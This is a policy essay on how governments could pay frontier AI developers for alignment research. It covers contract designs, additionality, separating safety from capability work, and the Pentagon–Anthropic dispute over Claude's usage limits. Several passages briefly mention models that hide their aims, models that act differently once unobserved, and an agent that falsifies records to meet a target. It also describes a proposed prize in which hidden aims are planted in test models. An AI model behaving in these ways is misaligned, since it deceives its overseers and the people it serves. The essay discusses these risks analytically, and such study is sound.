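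This work fits the definition of alignment research, and a company does it under a public research contract. But Kitware is a contractor that adapts existing models, not a frontier developer. The program also focuses on a narrower question than those that worry many alignment researchers, which is whether a system shares a person's priorities in a known type of decision. A much more capable model might match those priorities in every test and act differently once it had more freedom.

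DARPA's other programs are mainly about security and reliability. One develops methods for attacking and testing the AI in battlefield systems, and another looks for mathematical guarantees of what an AI system can do. In its AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in 2025, teams built systems that found and repaired flaws in software. Here too, developers supported a public program, with Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI contributing technology and expertise.

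The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended something closer to a public alignment program. It called on DARPA to work with CAISI and NSF on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and on ways to control AI systems and make them resistant to attack. Defense agencies have a use for all of this research, because an officer who cannot tell why a system recommended a target has little basis for trusting it. The plan left Congress and the agencies to find the money for the program.

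The Energy Department has the most money for AI projects. It leads the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025 to speed up scientific research with AI. By July 2026, federal agencies had committed over $5 billion to the mission across 278 projects (Stan, *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*, 2026). In October, the department announced 12 second-phase awards worth $159 million and six first-phase projects, completing a first-year group of 297 (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026).

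The October awards include funding for a digital model of an experimental fusion device, better predictions of the shapes of RNA molecules, and software to design computer chips for space. The researchers use AI as a tool and may have to make it reliable enough for their own work, but they are not trying to solve alignment for other users. The round was worth about four times as much as the entire Alignment Project.

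General research budgets may also shrink. The president's science adviser told Congress in July that total federal research funding would fall in 2027 (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). The House would cut NSF by 20 percent, to $7.0 billion, while the president asked for a cut of nearly 55 percent (COSSA, 2026, *FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Analysis*). Senators have proposed a modest increase (McKenzie, 2026, *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed*). A new alignment program at NSF would have to compete with existing grants for what may be a smaller budget.

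### Alignment research inside a frontier developer

Some of the Pentagon's money probably pays for alignment work in the narrow sense of making a system pursue its user's aims. An AI agent that orders spare parts has to understand what the supply officer meant, and it must not meet its target by falsifying the stock records. Engineers have to test for both problems and correct them. Commercial customers want the same thing from an agent that handles invoices, so developers would have to do much of this work even without a government contract.

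Public money is harder to find for research that customers do not demand, such as research on whether a model's good behavior in tests will continue as it becomes more capable. The passages The Intercept quotes from the Pentagon agreements do not clearly commission such research from a frontier developer, though the risk-forecasting clause comes closest. NIST announced no payments under its testing agreements. The three projects that Britain's institute highlights are at universities and a nonprofit.

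A government contract for alignment research could still exist. The redacted parts of the Pentagon agreements could contain one, and intelligence agencies rarely publish what they buy. A developer could also be a minor partner in a project led by a university or defense contractor, and the announcement might not name it. If any such award is similar in size to the Alignment Project's individual grants, it would be worth at most £1 million, while the companies now earn billions each quarter.

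## How could a contract be written to pay for alignment research at a frontier developer?

Frontier developers have more money than any agency is likely to offer them, and outsiders can't easily tell which of their research would have happened anyway. A contract for alignment research therefore has to get a developer to do work it would otherwise skip.

### Why a government might pay

Some alignment research helps every developer but earns little for the company that does it. Suppose a company finds a reliable way to detect whether a model is hiding its aims. If the company publishes the method, competitors can use it for free, and if it keeps the method secret, everyone else's models stay as risky as before. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a study of insurance for frontier AI, argues that too little exploratory safety research probably gets done because of such spillovers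 and large upfront costs, and that public grants are therefore essential.

*Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* (Kraprayoon, 2025), a memo for the Federation of American Scientists, points out that companies fix failures that drive customers away. They have less reason to study how unexpected abilities emerge in larger models, because that research is expensive and brings little immediate return. They also have little reason to study what goes wrong when many companies' AI agents interact, because nobody knows who would be liable.

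*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show how a developer can underinvest in safety even when its customers want it. One developer supplies a model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. If the model gives bad legal advice about a canceled booking, the agency suffers. Both the agencies and the developer can pay for extra safety training. The developer's training helps every agency, but the developer negotiates a fee with each one separately and captures only part of the benefit.

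When the agencies pay by subscription and also do some safety training of their own, the model implies that

developer's safety data ÷ amount that would maximize the industry's profit = φ^(1/(1 − ρ))

Here φ is the developer's bargaining power and ρ is how well its general training carries over to the agencies' particular tasks, both on a scale from 0 to 1. If both are 0.5, the developer collects a quarter of the safety data that would be best for the industry as a whole.

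In the same model, subsidizing the developer's safety training makes the product safer only if the agencies have already stopped their own training. Otherwise, the agencies do less as the developer does more, and the overall level of safety stays the same. This matters less for basic alignment research, such as the study of hidden aims, because a travel agency would not do that research anyway. Tsoy also leaves out catastrophic risks, which are the main reason many people want alignment research.

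Developers also have access that outsiders lack. The economist Samuel Hammond argued in *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023) that few researchers could study large models without restrictions, and that fewer still had the computing power for extensive tests. He noted that companies were not rushing to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on models that performed worse but were easier to understand.

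This argument is weaker than it was, because anyone can now download capable open models. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues estimate that Chinese and open models trail the frontier by around eight months. Outsiders can therefore do a great deal of alignment research on fairly recent models, but not on models still in training or unreleased.

### Why it might not

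*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a reading of the company's securities filing, reports that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion of it. Forlini (2026) reports that the company plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute. A $100 million contract would be less than 0.1 percent of Anthropic's cash. The company can already afford the research such a contract would buy, so money alone would change very little. The contract would have to make alignment research more attractive than other uses of the same people and computers.

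Developers also profit from some alignment research. The best example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give the kind they prefer. Alignment researchers helped develop the method, and companies adopted it because it made chatbots much more useful. A public contract for that work today would mostly pay for ordinary product development.

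Tsoy finds that governments can also raise safety spending without subsidies, by using audits and fines. But both reduce companies' profits, and very strict rules could slow the use of AI or drive a developer out of the market. Subsidies avoid these problems at the taxpayer's expense, although the government could recover part of the cost by taxing the companies that benefit.

Another objection is that a developer could move existing alignment staff onto the contract, or describe other research as alignment. Outsiders would struggle to notice, because they have no good measure of what developers do now. In a newspaper column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) guesses that everyone working on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight. *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?* counts companies' publications instead, but its author admits that the connection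 between publications and real effort is doubtful.

A contract for alignment research should measure the resources a developer devotes to it rather than rely on promises. In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years, to aligning superintelligent AI (Gan 2026, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*). Less than a year later, it dissolved the team responsible for that work. The pledge gave outsiders no way to check how much computing power the team had received.

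These objections rule out a general subsidy for safety teams. They are weaker against a contract for specific research that the developer has little commercial reason to do, provided the agency can check that the developer does not cut similar work of its own.

### Four kinds of contract

An agency could pay for the research itself, pay for a result, promise to buy a safer product, or pay outsiders to study the developer's models. The terms below are the most natural ones for each design, but the parties could negotiate others.

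| Design | Who sets the question | How the agency checks success | Who may publish | Who owns the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-reimbursement research contract | The agency sets the broad question and the developer proposes methods | Specialists review the work and auditors review the costs | The developer, if the contract allows open publication | The developer, with a license for the government |
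| Payment for tested results | The agency, by designing the test | Independent testers run it | The developer; the agency can make publication a condition of payment | The developer, unless it agrees to give the agency rights |
| Purchase commitment | The agency, by setting an assurance standard | Independent testers certify the finished system | The developer decides whether to publish its methods | The developer; the agency buys the right to use the system |
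| Outside laboratory with access to models | The laboratory, within a field the agency has chosen | Expert reviewers judge the work and others try to repeat it | The laboratory, after the developer checks for secrets | The laboratory or a shared pool; the developer keeps its model |

#### Cost-reimbursement research contracts

This design suits questions with no clear end point, such as whether a model that behaves well in tests will still do so when it becomes more capable. An agency could pay for a team to work on such a question for three years without knowing what the answer would look like. The developer would not lose money if the first few ideas failed.

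Computing power makes this design harder to use than it was at Bell Labs. Anthropic describes its computing power as "a single, fungible pool" for research, customers and internal use, according to Gan, and says that demand has usually exceeded supply. Suppose an hour of computing costs a developer $2 and a customer would pay $5 for it. If the agency repays only the $2, the developer loses the $3 it would have made from the customer. It would then have good reason to put staff on the contract but give them very little computing power. The agency should therefore require a set amount of computing power as well as a set number of researchers.

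The contract could also state where that computing comes from. In Gan's model of a frontier developer, extra computing for safety research must be taken either from serving customers or from capability research, which makes models more powerful. Taking it from capability research delays better products but also gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability arrives.

Which source burdens customers less, for a given reduction in risk, depends on how the company divides its computing. In one developer's 2026 accounts, at least 73 percent of computing costs were for uses other than serving paying customers. At that share, capability research is the source that burdens customers less in the model. The exact share at which the answer changes depends on assumptions about the speed of AI progress that nobody can check yet.

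A contract for alignment research needs different ownership terms from a normal defense contract. Trope's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* describes guidance from August 2025 in which the Pentagon told contracting officers to get the rights needed to use, repair and upgrade an AI system throughout its life. The department had learned from aircraft such as the C-17 and F-22 that without those rights it could depend on the original manufacturer for decades.

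The public benefits most from alignment research when other developers adopt a successful method. A license that covers only the government's own use would not allow that. If an agency is paying because the research helps everyone, it should insist on publication or on a license that competitors can use. The developer will probably ask for more money in return, and some methods may reveal too much about its models to publish in full.

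Trope notes that federal contracts also usually require a company to keep working during a dispute, while commercial contracts seldom do. That requirement would keep a dispute from suddenly stopping a long research project, but it would make some developers hesitate to sign.

#### Payment for tested results

In a prize competition, the agency announces a test and pays whoever passes it. A 2010 law already lets federal agencies run such competitions. Fist and colleagues recommend them for problems with a clear goal but no obvious best team or approach. They propose one for technology that verifies how companies and countries use AI chips. In its most ambitious version, each team receives a small computing cluster and makes mock agreements with the other teams about how to use it. Teams win money for breaking an agreement without getting caught, or for proving that another team broke one.

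An alignment competition could work similarly. The agency would train several models, give some of them a hidden aim, and pay teams that identified which models had one and what it was. Teams would see the models only during the test, which would make it harder to prepare a method that worked only on those models. The main weakness is that an aim the agency planted may be easier to find than one that developed by accident.

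The funding needed depends heavily on the problem. *Expert Survey* (2025), a study of research priorities in AI reliability and security, asked specialists which areas would improve substantially with $10 million over two years. A prize of that size could plausibly work in those areas. Other areas the specialists rated as important, such as securing the AI supply chain, seemed to need larger and longer investments, so a research contract would suit them better.

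Payment for results does not guarantee additional research either, because a developer may win the prize with a method it has already finished. The agency would still get the method published, which may be worth paying for.

#### Purchase commitments

Under a purchase commitment, the agency promises to buy a certain amount of a product if someone develops a version that meets a standard. This arrangement comes closest to the guaranteed demand that led Cold War contractors to spend their own money on research. Fist and colleagues propose such commitments for antiviral drugs that would work against many viruses. Kraprayoon suggests them for some AI security technology, such as secure facilities for training large models, but does not work out a price or a standard.

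The promise has to be large to have much effect. Suppose a developer would have to spend $200 million on research to meet the standard and earns 20 cents of profit on each dollar of sales. To break even, it would need $1 billion in orders if it were certain to succeed, or $2 billion if it had a 50 percent chance. Only sales the developer would not have made anyway count toward this total, and government agencies already want these companies' products.

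There is also no adequate standard for alignment yet. An agency can require an AI system to follow orders correctly in 99.9 percent of tests, which might well improve ordinary reliability. But nobody knows how to certify that a model would behave the same way when it had more freedom or could tell that nobody was checking. Until researchers can write a test for that, a purchase commitment will mostly pay for the kinds of safety customers can already see.

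#### Outside laboratories with access to models

An agency could pay a university or nonprofit laboratory to do the research and sign a separate agreement with a developer for access. The government would then not pay for the developer's own alignment staff. The access agreement would have to specify which models the researchers can study, whether they can examine a model's internal workings, and how much computing power they get. It should also set a deadline for the developer's review of any publication and limit that review to trade secrets and security.

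Developers have accepted parts of this arrangement before. *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit* (Haven, 2024) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to let the US AI Safety Institute test models before and after release. Anthropic and Amazon Web Services offered computing resources to Britain's Alignment Project, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. The UK government valued Amazon's share at up to £5 million.

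Companies have been much more generous to the Genesis Mission, whose consortium received $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits from companies including Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026). *Genesis Mission's Unique Contracting Model Spurs Industry Contributions* (Host, 2026) explains that companies contribute in the hope of later revenue. Credits also usually cost a company less than their stated value. An alignment program offers less chance of later sales, so it might have to pay for access that Genesis gets for free.

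Of the four designs, this one works best for research that outsiders can do with released models or occasional access to newer ones. It works less well for research that has to happen during training, because a developer is unlikely to let outsiders change a very expensive training run. For that, the agency would probably need a research contract with the developer itself.

### An invented budget

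In a hypothetical case, a developer spends $300 million a year of its own money on alignment research and then receives a $100 million research contract. It may keep spending the full $300 million or use the contract money to replace some of it.

| Cut in the developer's own spending | Developer's own spending afterward | Total alignment research | Additionality | Public cost of each extra dollar of research |
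|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $300 million | $400 million | 1 | $1 |
| $60 million | $240 million | $340 million | 0.4 | $2.50 |
| $100 million | $200 million | $300 million | 0 | There is no extra research |

In all three cases the developer could do excellent work under the contract, send accurate bills and pass an ordinary audit. The cut happens elsewhere in the company, so the agency needs terms that cover alignment research it is not paying for:

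| Contract term | Would it reveal the $60 million cut? |
|---|---|
| Invoices and time sheets for the contract | No. The developer really did $100 million of work |
| A record of what the contract's staff did before | Partly. It would show alignment staff moving to the contract, but not whether the company replaced them |
| An audited yearly statement of all alignment spending, starting the year before the contract | Yes, if the definition of alignment research stays the same |
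| Outside auditors who check how much computing goes to alignment | Yes, if the company cut computing; no, if it cut only salaries |

The last of these terms comes from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for regulating AI companies, under which auditors would have access much like that of trusted employees. The group proposes this to enforce a law, but an agency could put the same right in a contract. Technology that verifies how a company uses its chips might eventually make auditing easier. Fist and colleagues report that, by some estimates, barely 50 people in the world are working on it.

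Once the agency can see that the developer has cut its own spending, it can refuse to replace that money. For example, it could agree to fund only research above the $300 million the developer spent earlier. If the developer did $340 million of alignment research in total, the agency would pay $40 million instead of $100 million. The developer would be back to spending $300 million of its own money, and additionality would be 1. Many federal grants to states have a similar condition, known as maintenance of effort.

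A fixed baseline works badly for a company that is growing quickly. If the developer had planned to raise its own alignment budget to $400 million but drops the increase after winning the contract, the auditors will find no cut even though the contract has added nothing.

A better baseline would be alignment's share of research computing. If alignment took 5 percent before the contract, the developer would have to keep paying for 5 percent as its research grew, in addition to the contract's work. This baseline still doesn't account for a developer that had already planned to raise the share. It also gives the developer a reason to report a low figure before signing and a high one afterward, so the same auditor should apply the same definition in both years.

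### Telling alignment work from capability work

All of these terms depend on knowing what counts as alignment research. Suppose a developer asks for money to train a model to check its reasoning before it answers. The model would make fewer false statements, which sounds like alignment, but it would probably also get better at mathematics and programming, which the developer could sell. Even though the proposal was honest, the government might be paying to develop the company's next product.

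*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) recommends measuring whether a safety method also improves general abilities, such as recognizing images or playing video games. It cites anomaly detection (noticing when an input is unlike anything in the training data) as an example of safety research that can advance without much effect on those abilities.

*Safetywashing* (2024) applies a similar idea to the tests themselves. The title refers to presenting gains in capability as progress in safety. If scores on a safety test rise whenever models become generally more capable, a higher score may be very weak evidence of progress in safety research. The paper therefore recommends that designers of safety tests report how closely their results correlate with general capability.

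An agency could judge the self-checking project by comparing its gain in honesty with the gain expected from capability alone. Suppose that among existing models, each 10-point rise in general capability comes with an 8-point rise on an honesty test, and that the new training method raises capability by 5 points and honesty by 12. The capability gain would explain about 4 of those 12 points, leaving 8 that might be due to better alignment. If honesty had risen by only 4 points, the agency would have little reason to call the project alignment research.

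This works only when a useful test already exists. Much alignment research is an attempt to understand models or invent better tests, and it may produce no score for years. A developer could also choose the capability tests that its method affects least.

The AI Futures Project thinks regulators will find it very hard to separate safety research from capability research, partly because most projects contain some of each. It proposes making companies publish the code and results of whatever they count as safety research. A company that disguised capability research as safety research would then pay for all of it while giving the benefits to its competitors. The penalty would be weaker under an agency's contract, because the government would be paying for the research.

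Requiring researchers to publish has drawbacks. They might avoid using the company's newest code, since publishing would reveal it, and their work could become less relevant to the newest models. Any capability discoveries would also spread to everyone, including companies with worse safety practices. The AI Futures Project would start with a small publication requirement, allow some exceptions, and expand the requirement if the published work turned out to be mostly about safety.

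Alternatively, auditors could inspect the research privately and estimate how much the developer would gain by using it in its own products. This fits a contract well because the agency needs to know whether the company would have paid for the research anyway, more than whether it counts as "alignment" or "capability." The agency could cover the whole cost of research with no clear commercial value and only a small share of a project like the self-checking model. Auditors would sometimes misjudge the share, but that would do less damage than paying the full cost of product development presented as alignment research.

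### Published proposals

Kraprayoon's plan is mainly a version of the outside-laboratory design. DARPA and NSF would lead a consortium of companies, universities and government agencies, using other transaction agreements. Companies would provide models and computing credits. In return, they would get help from government-funded researchers, early access to the results and shared rights to use them. The plan also includes prizes, small fast grants and a fellowship program costing about $40 million a year.

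Kraprayoon suggests that agencies could avoid the need for new money by redirecting 5 to 10 percent of their existing AI research funds. At NSF, which spends over $700 million a year on AI, that would be at least $35 million to $70 million a year. This seems feasible as a start, though other AI researchers would lose the same amount.

The memo argues that companies would cooperate because they need better security to sell to regulated industries. That is convincing for protecting models from theft, but less so for alignment problems that customers can't see. The memo's ownership terms also poorly suit research meant to help everyone, because companies would keep full commercial rights and the government would get unlimited rights only for its own purposes. As an alternative, the memo mentions a patent pool, which would let companies use one another's inventions under a single agreement. That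 would spread the benefits further, although much alignment research produces nothing to patent.

Fist and colleagues, writing for the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, come closest to recommending direct payment. They want the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), since renamed CAISSI, to sign contracts with frontier developers. The contracts could subsidize computing for alignment teams, help companies install controls on their models, or pay for better monitoring. Under their proposal, the center would have a budget of at least $84 million a year and 184 staff.

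The $84 million is a small amount for this industry, and much of it would go to the center's own staff and testing. If half were left for contracts and split equally among four developers, each would get $10.5 million. That could pay for one well-chosen project that a company had refused to fund, but it would not noticeably enlarge a big alignment team. The proposal also does not explain how the center would prevent a developer from using the subsidy to replace its own computing budget, so the proposal would need terms like those in the invented budget.

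Hammond's "Manhattan Project for AI Safety" is much more ambitious. Under the Foundation for American Innovation plan, the government would

- bring the leading developers together to share their plans in confidence and agree on safety rules;
- build highly secure data centers cut off from outside networks;
- compel the companies to work together on alignment and test risky models in those centers;
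- let outside scientists study the inner workings of large models; and
- train models for the government's own use.

Under Hammond's proposal, companies could continue low-risk work as before. They would have to accept safety tests and audits for somewhat more powerful models and could train the riskiest models only in government facilities. Hammond also wanted the government to train models more powerful than any company could profitably build, so that researchers could find the dangers of such models early.

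He acknowledged that such a project might accidentally create the superintelligent system it was supposed to guard against, but said it would be better to find out under controlled conditions than in a commercial product. This depends on the controls being good enough, which is one of the project's own research questions. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) suggests protections including a confidential way for staff to report concerns and an expert board with legal authority to stop the training of a new model.

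Hammond also worried that public research would duplicate or crowd out existing work. He wanted the leading alignment organizations, including the AI companies, to have a large say in its priorities or even to run it. That would help avoid duplication, but it could make crowding out worse, because a company that helps choose public projects can choose ones it had already budgeted for.

The plan's cost estimate is badly out of date. In 2023 Hammond thought several billion dollars would let the government push well beyond what companies were doing, since training GPT-4 had cost at most about $200 million. Anthropic alone now plans to spend up to $567 billion on computing. A government project could still do useful research for a few billion dollars, but it would be unlikely to get ahead of the industry.

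The government may also lack the legal power to force a developer to accept such a contract. The Defense Production Act allows the president to make companies accept certain contracts for national defense, and Hastings-Woodhouse notes that it might cover a government AI project. Whether the government could use it this way is disputed, especially without support from Congress or the courts. Alignment research also depends on the judgment of a few specialists, who could resign if they disliked the project.

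A law could require developers to do much of the same research without paying them for it. The AI Futures Project, for instance, suggests that developers might eventually have to use 25 percent of their computing power for published safety research or donate it to outside safety groups.

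## Would research paid for this way be independent?

An alignment researcher who finds a model unsafe for some use may disappoint both the executives who want to sell it and the agency that wants to use it. Public money affects these two pressures differently and also affects who judges the result, so it helps to separate three kinds of independence.

| Kind of independence | What it means | What a public contract does to it |
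|---|---|---|
| From commercial margins | The research continues when profits fall or the work earns nothing | Helps, for as long as the agency has a budget for it |
| From the sponsor's wishes | Researchers can report answers the agency dislikes | Harms, especially if the agency is also a large customer |
| Of the assessment from the company assessed | Someone with no stake in the product judges its safety | Harms if the agency pays the developer to judge its own model; helps if the agency pays an outsider |

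A contractor can gain one kind of independence while losing another. The prospect of production orders led Cold War contractors to spend their own money on research, but it also gave them a reason to please the buyer. Bell could be frank about the Safeguard missile defense system partly because it wanted no more work of that kind. An agency that uses the prospect of orders to get a developer to fund its own research should expect less candor.

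### Anthropic's two refusals

The best recent evidence of what a sponsor wants comes from the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which began over contract terms for using the company's model, Claude, rather than over research. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. Anthropic's terms for military customers allowed intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were only contractual, since Anthropic could neither see what the military asked Claude nor block a forbidden use. While the limits were in force, the Defense Department gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

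In fall 2025 Anthropic and the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began discussing Claude's use on GenAI.mil. The department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses." On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered similar language for all of the department's AI contracts. Lee, Barna and colleagues write in *Pentagon Releases Artificial Intelligence Strategy* that the new strategy defines responsible AI as systems without "ideological 'tuning'" and with no usage limits beyond those in law.

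Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. It refused to allow domestic mass surveillance, arguing that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. It refused to allow fully autonomous weapons because Claude could not yet operate them reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that the limits came from the company's knowledge of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes," and offered to help the department switch to another supplier.

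The refusal over weapons is more like alignment research than the refusal over surveillance is, because it rested partly on the company's own testing. An agency that pays for such tests may learn that it should not use the product as planned. Surveillance is more a question of policy, which a research contract could not settle.

### The supply-chain risk designation

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said the department had other suppliers that would never hold a veto over it. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant to keep untrustworthy products out of government systems, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide the model without restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

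The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the military and some others up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation and said that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defense. On the morning of March 4, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, emailed him about the latest contract draft, writing, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic received the formal notice of the designation the same day.

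The department then canceled its contracts with Anthropic. The company presented evidence in court that it could lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in business, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Its 2025 Pentagon agreement was worth at most $200 million. A sponsor can therefore cost a developer much more than the contract is worth.

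### The Pentagon's argument

The Pentagon argues that elected leaders and their commanders should decide how to fight, within the legal limits that Congress and the courts set on surveillance and weapons. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions" of the military. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a frequent critic of both AI companies and the Pentagon, shares part of this concern. She told The Intercept she was worried to see private corporations making decisions about warfare that belong to states.

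Officials also feared that Claude might fail when they needed it. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had suggested officials could call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of its limits. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation abroad. Press reports identified the operation as the January 2026 capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Michael concluded that the company might disable its software. He added that nobody can fully inspect a model for hidden biases, and that its maker could change its behavior in later versions.

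Thayer (2026) makes a similar case from outside the government in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He writes that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but that the military faces real uncertainty when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful uses.

These are good reasons to buy from someone else, because a commander needs to know in advance whether a tool will work and shouldn't have to call the manufacturer to find out. They are much weaker reasons to stop an aircraft maker from using Claude in its payroll department, as Hegseth's announcement would have done.

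### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic replied that it could not access a model once the military was running it. It said it could change Claude's behavior only by supplying a new version, which the department and its cloud providers would test first. Amodei had also told the department that Anthropic did not object to Claude's use in the operation Michael mentioned.

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so the company sued in two courts:

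| | 2010 law on national security systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk the law covers | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | Any person may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Court | Federal district court in Northern California | Federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | August 27, 2026: unlawful | September 25, 2026: lawful, by 2 votes to 1 |
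| Why the government acted | To punish the company's public criticism | Because the company refused a contract term |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had backed away from its claim about secret access to Claude and was left arguing that it could not trust a company that criticized it. She also thought officials had not acted as if they feared sabotage. They had threatened to force Anthropic to supply Claude, kept negotiating after the designation, and later discussed working with the company on Mythos, a model with advanced cyber abilities. Lin stressed that the department was free to choose another supplier.

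The D.C. Circuit's majority read the 2018 law as covering even a supplier with good intentions. The judges wrote that its definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." They accepted that Anthropic might have no remote switch, but reasoned that it shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a new version, and that the military cannot use an old version forever. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had meant only deceptive sabotage, and warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's terms or risk the same label.

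CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) argues that the ruling turns a defense against foreign espionage into a way to pressure suppliers. CCIA is a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case, but the concern applies to alignment research too, since it also changes how a model behaves through training. If an alignment team trained a model to decline a lawful military task because the model performed it unreliably, the department could arguably treat that as manipulation under the majority's reading.

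On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* (Morse, 2026) predicted on November 20 that the court would probably grant the request, because it had reversed rulings in favor of the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. The designation under the 2018 law remains in effect unless a court sets it aside.

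### Replacing a supplier

The military moved most of its classified AI work to other companies without waiting for the courts. Michael told reporters that about 90 percent had moved by September 10 and that the military expected to finish that month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Work on Maven, a military data system that uses Palantir software, had moved months earlier. Michael said relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, since any developer could fall behind.

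That is sensible purchasing, but it means no single supplier can refuse a demand and expect to keep the work. Bell withdrew from Safeguard gradually because the Army had nobody else ready to finish it, whereas the Pentagon replaced most of Anthropic's classified work in about six months. Anthropic could afford the loss because commercial income protected its independence, much as telephone income had protected Bell's. If the Pentagon had been paying for an alignment team at Anthropic, that team would presumably have lost its funding too.

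OpenAI reached an agreement with the Department of Defense for classified networks on February 27, the day of Anthropic's deadline. It announced limits that sounded much like Anthropic's, including no mass domestic surveillance and no directing of autonomous weapons. Laperruque (2026), in *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense*, points out that the published terms tie the surveillance limit to existing law and prohibit only "intentional" or "deliberate" surveillance. The military could still analyze data on Americans it collected incidentally, for example in a large purchase of phone location data. OpenAI later excluded military intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, from the agreement, which Laperruque considers a meaningful restriction.

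### "Minimal refusal rates"

Developers train their public models to refuse some requests, such as help with building weapons of mass destruction. In an updated version of its 2025 agreement with OpenAI, the Pentagon asked the company to test and refine "mission models," defined as models for national security that "have minimal refusal rates," according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*.

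OpenAI denies that it agreed to this. A spokesman, Nate Evans, said the department proposed the wording in a draft, OpenAI rejected it, and the signed agreement does not include it. But OpenAI and the government signed a separate document on February 6 accepting a version with the same number. Both accounts could be true if the draft and the final text shared that number.

The government changed its account of the document several times. The Intercept had asked only for final, signed agreements, and none of the papers it received was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that this one was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI. A Pentagon official then suggested it might be a draft but could not explain why the department had released it. Days afterward the lawyer said it was not the final version and promised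 the correct one, but gave no date. A Pentagon spokesman later said the phrase was not in any "active" contract with OpenAI, which does not rule out an earlier contract.

OpenAI's denial is specific and may well be right, but neither side has published the text that would prove it. The February 27 agreement has a section with the same heading, but the government redacted all of it. Even a rejected draft is good evidence of what the sponsor wanted.

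An agency can reasonably ask for fewer refusals. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of the agency's prompts, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. Khlaaf thinks the Pentagon's phrase probably meant few or no safeguards. In either case, an agency that wants a model to do what its users ask has much less reason to pay for research on when the model should decline. Alignment means pursuing the aims of both developers and users, and in these disputes the two wanted different things.

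### CAISSI and the White House

A neutral government agency could award safety contracts or judge the results. In the United States the obvious candidate is CAISSI, which the Institute for Progress has proposed as a source of such contracts. In November 2026 the Associated Press reported that CAISSI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story, published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), relies on two anonymous former officials.

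In October, an earlier Reuters report, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relayed an account from The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the center.

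The center has had other problems. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST now runs it as acting director. The center also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might soften or suppress findings to suit the industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the center more influence and money. There is no public evidence that anyone has changed a test result, but while the reports remain unpublished, a developer or a voter could not easily find out if someone had.

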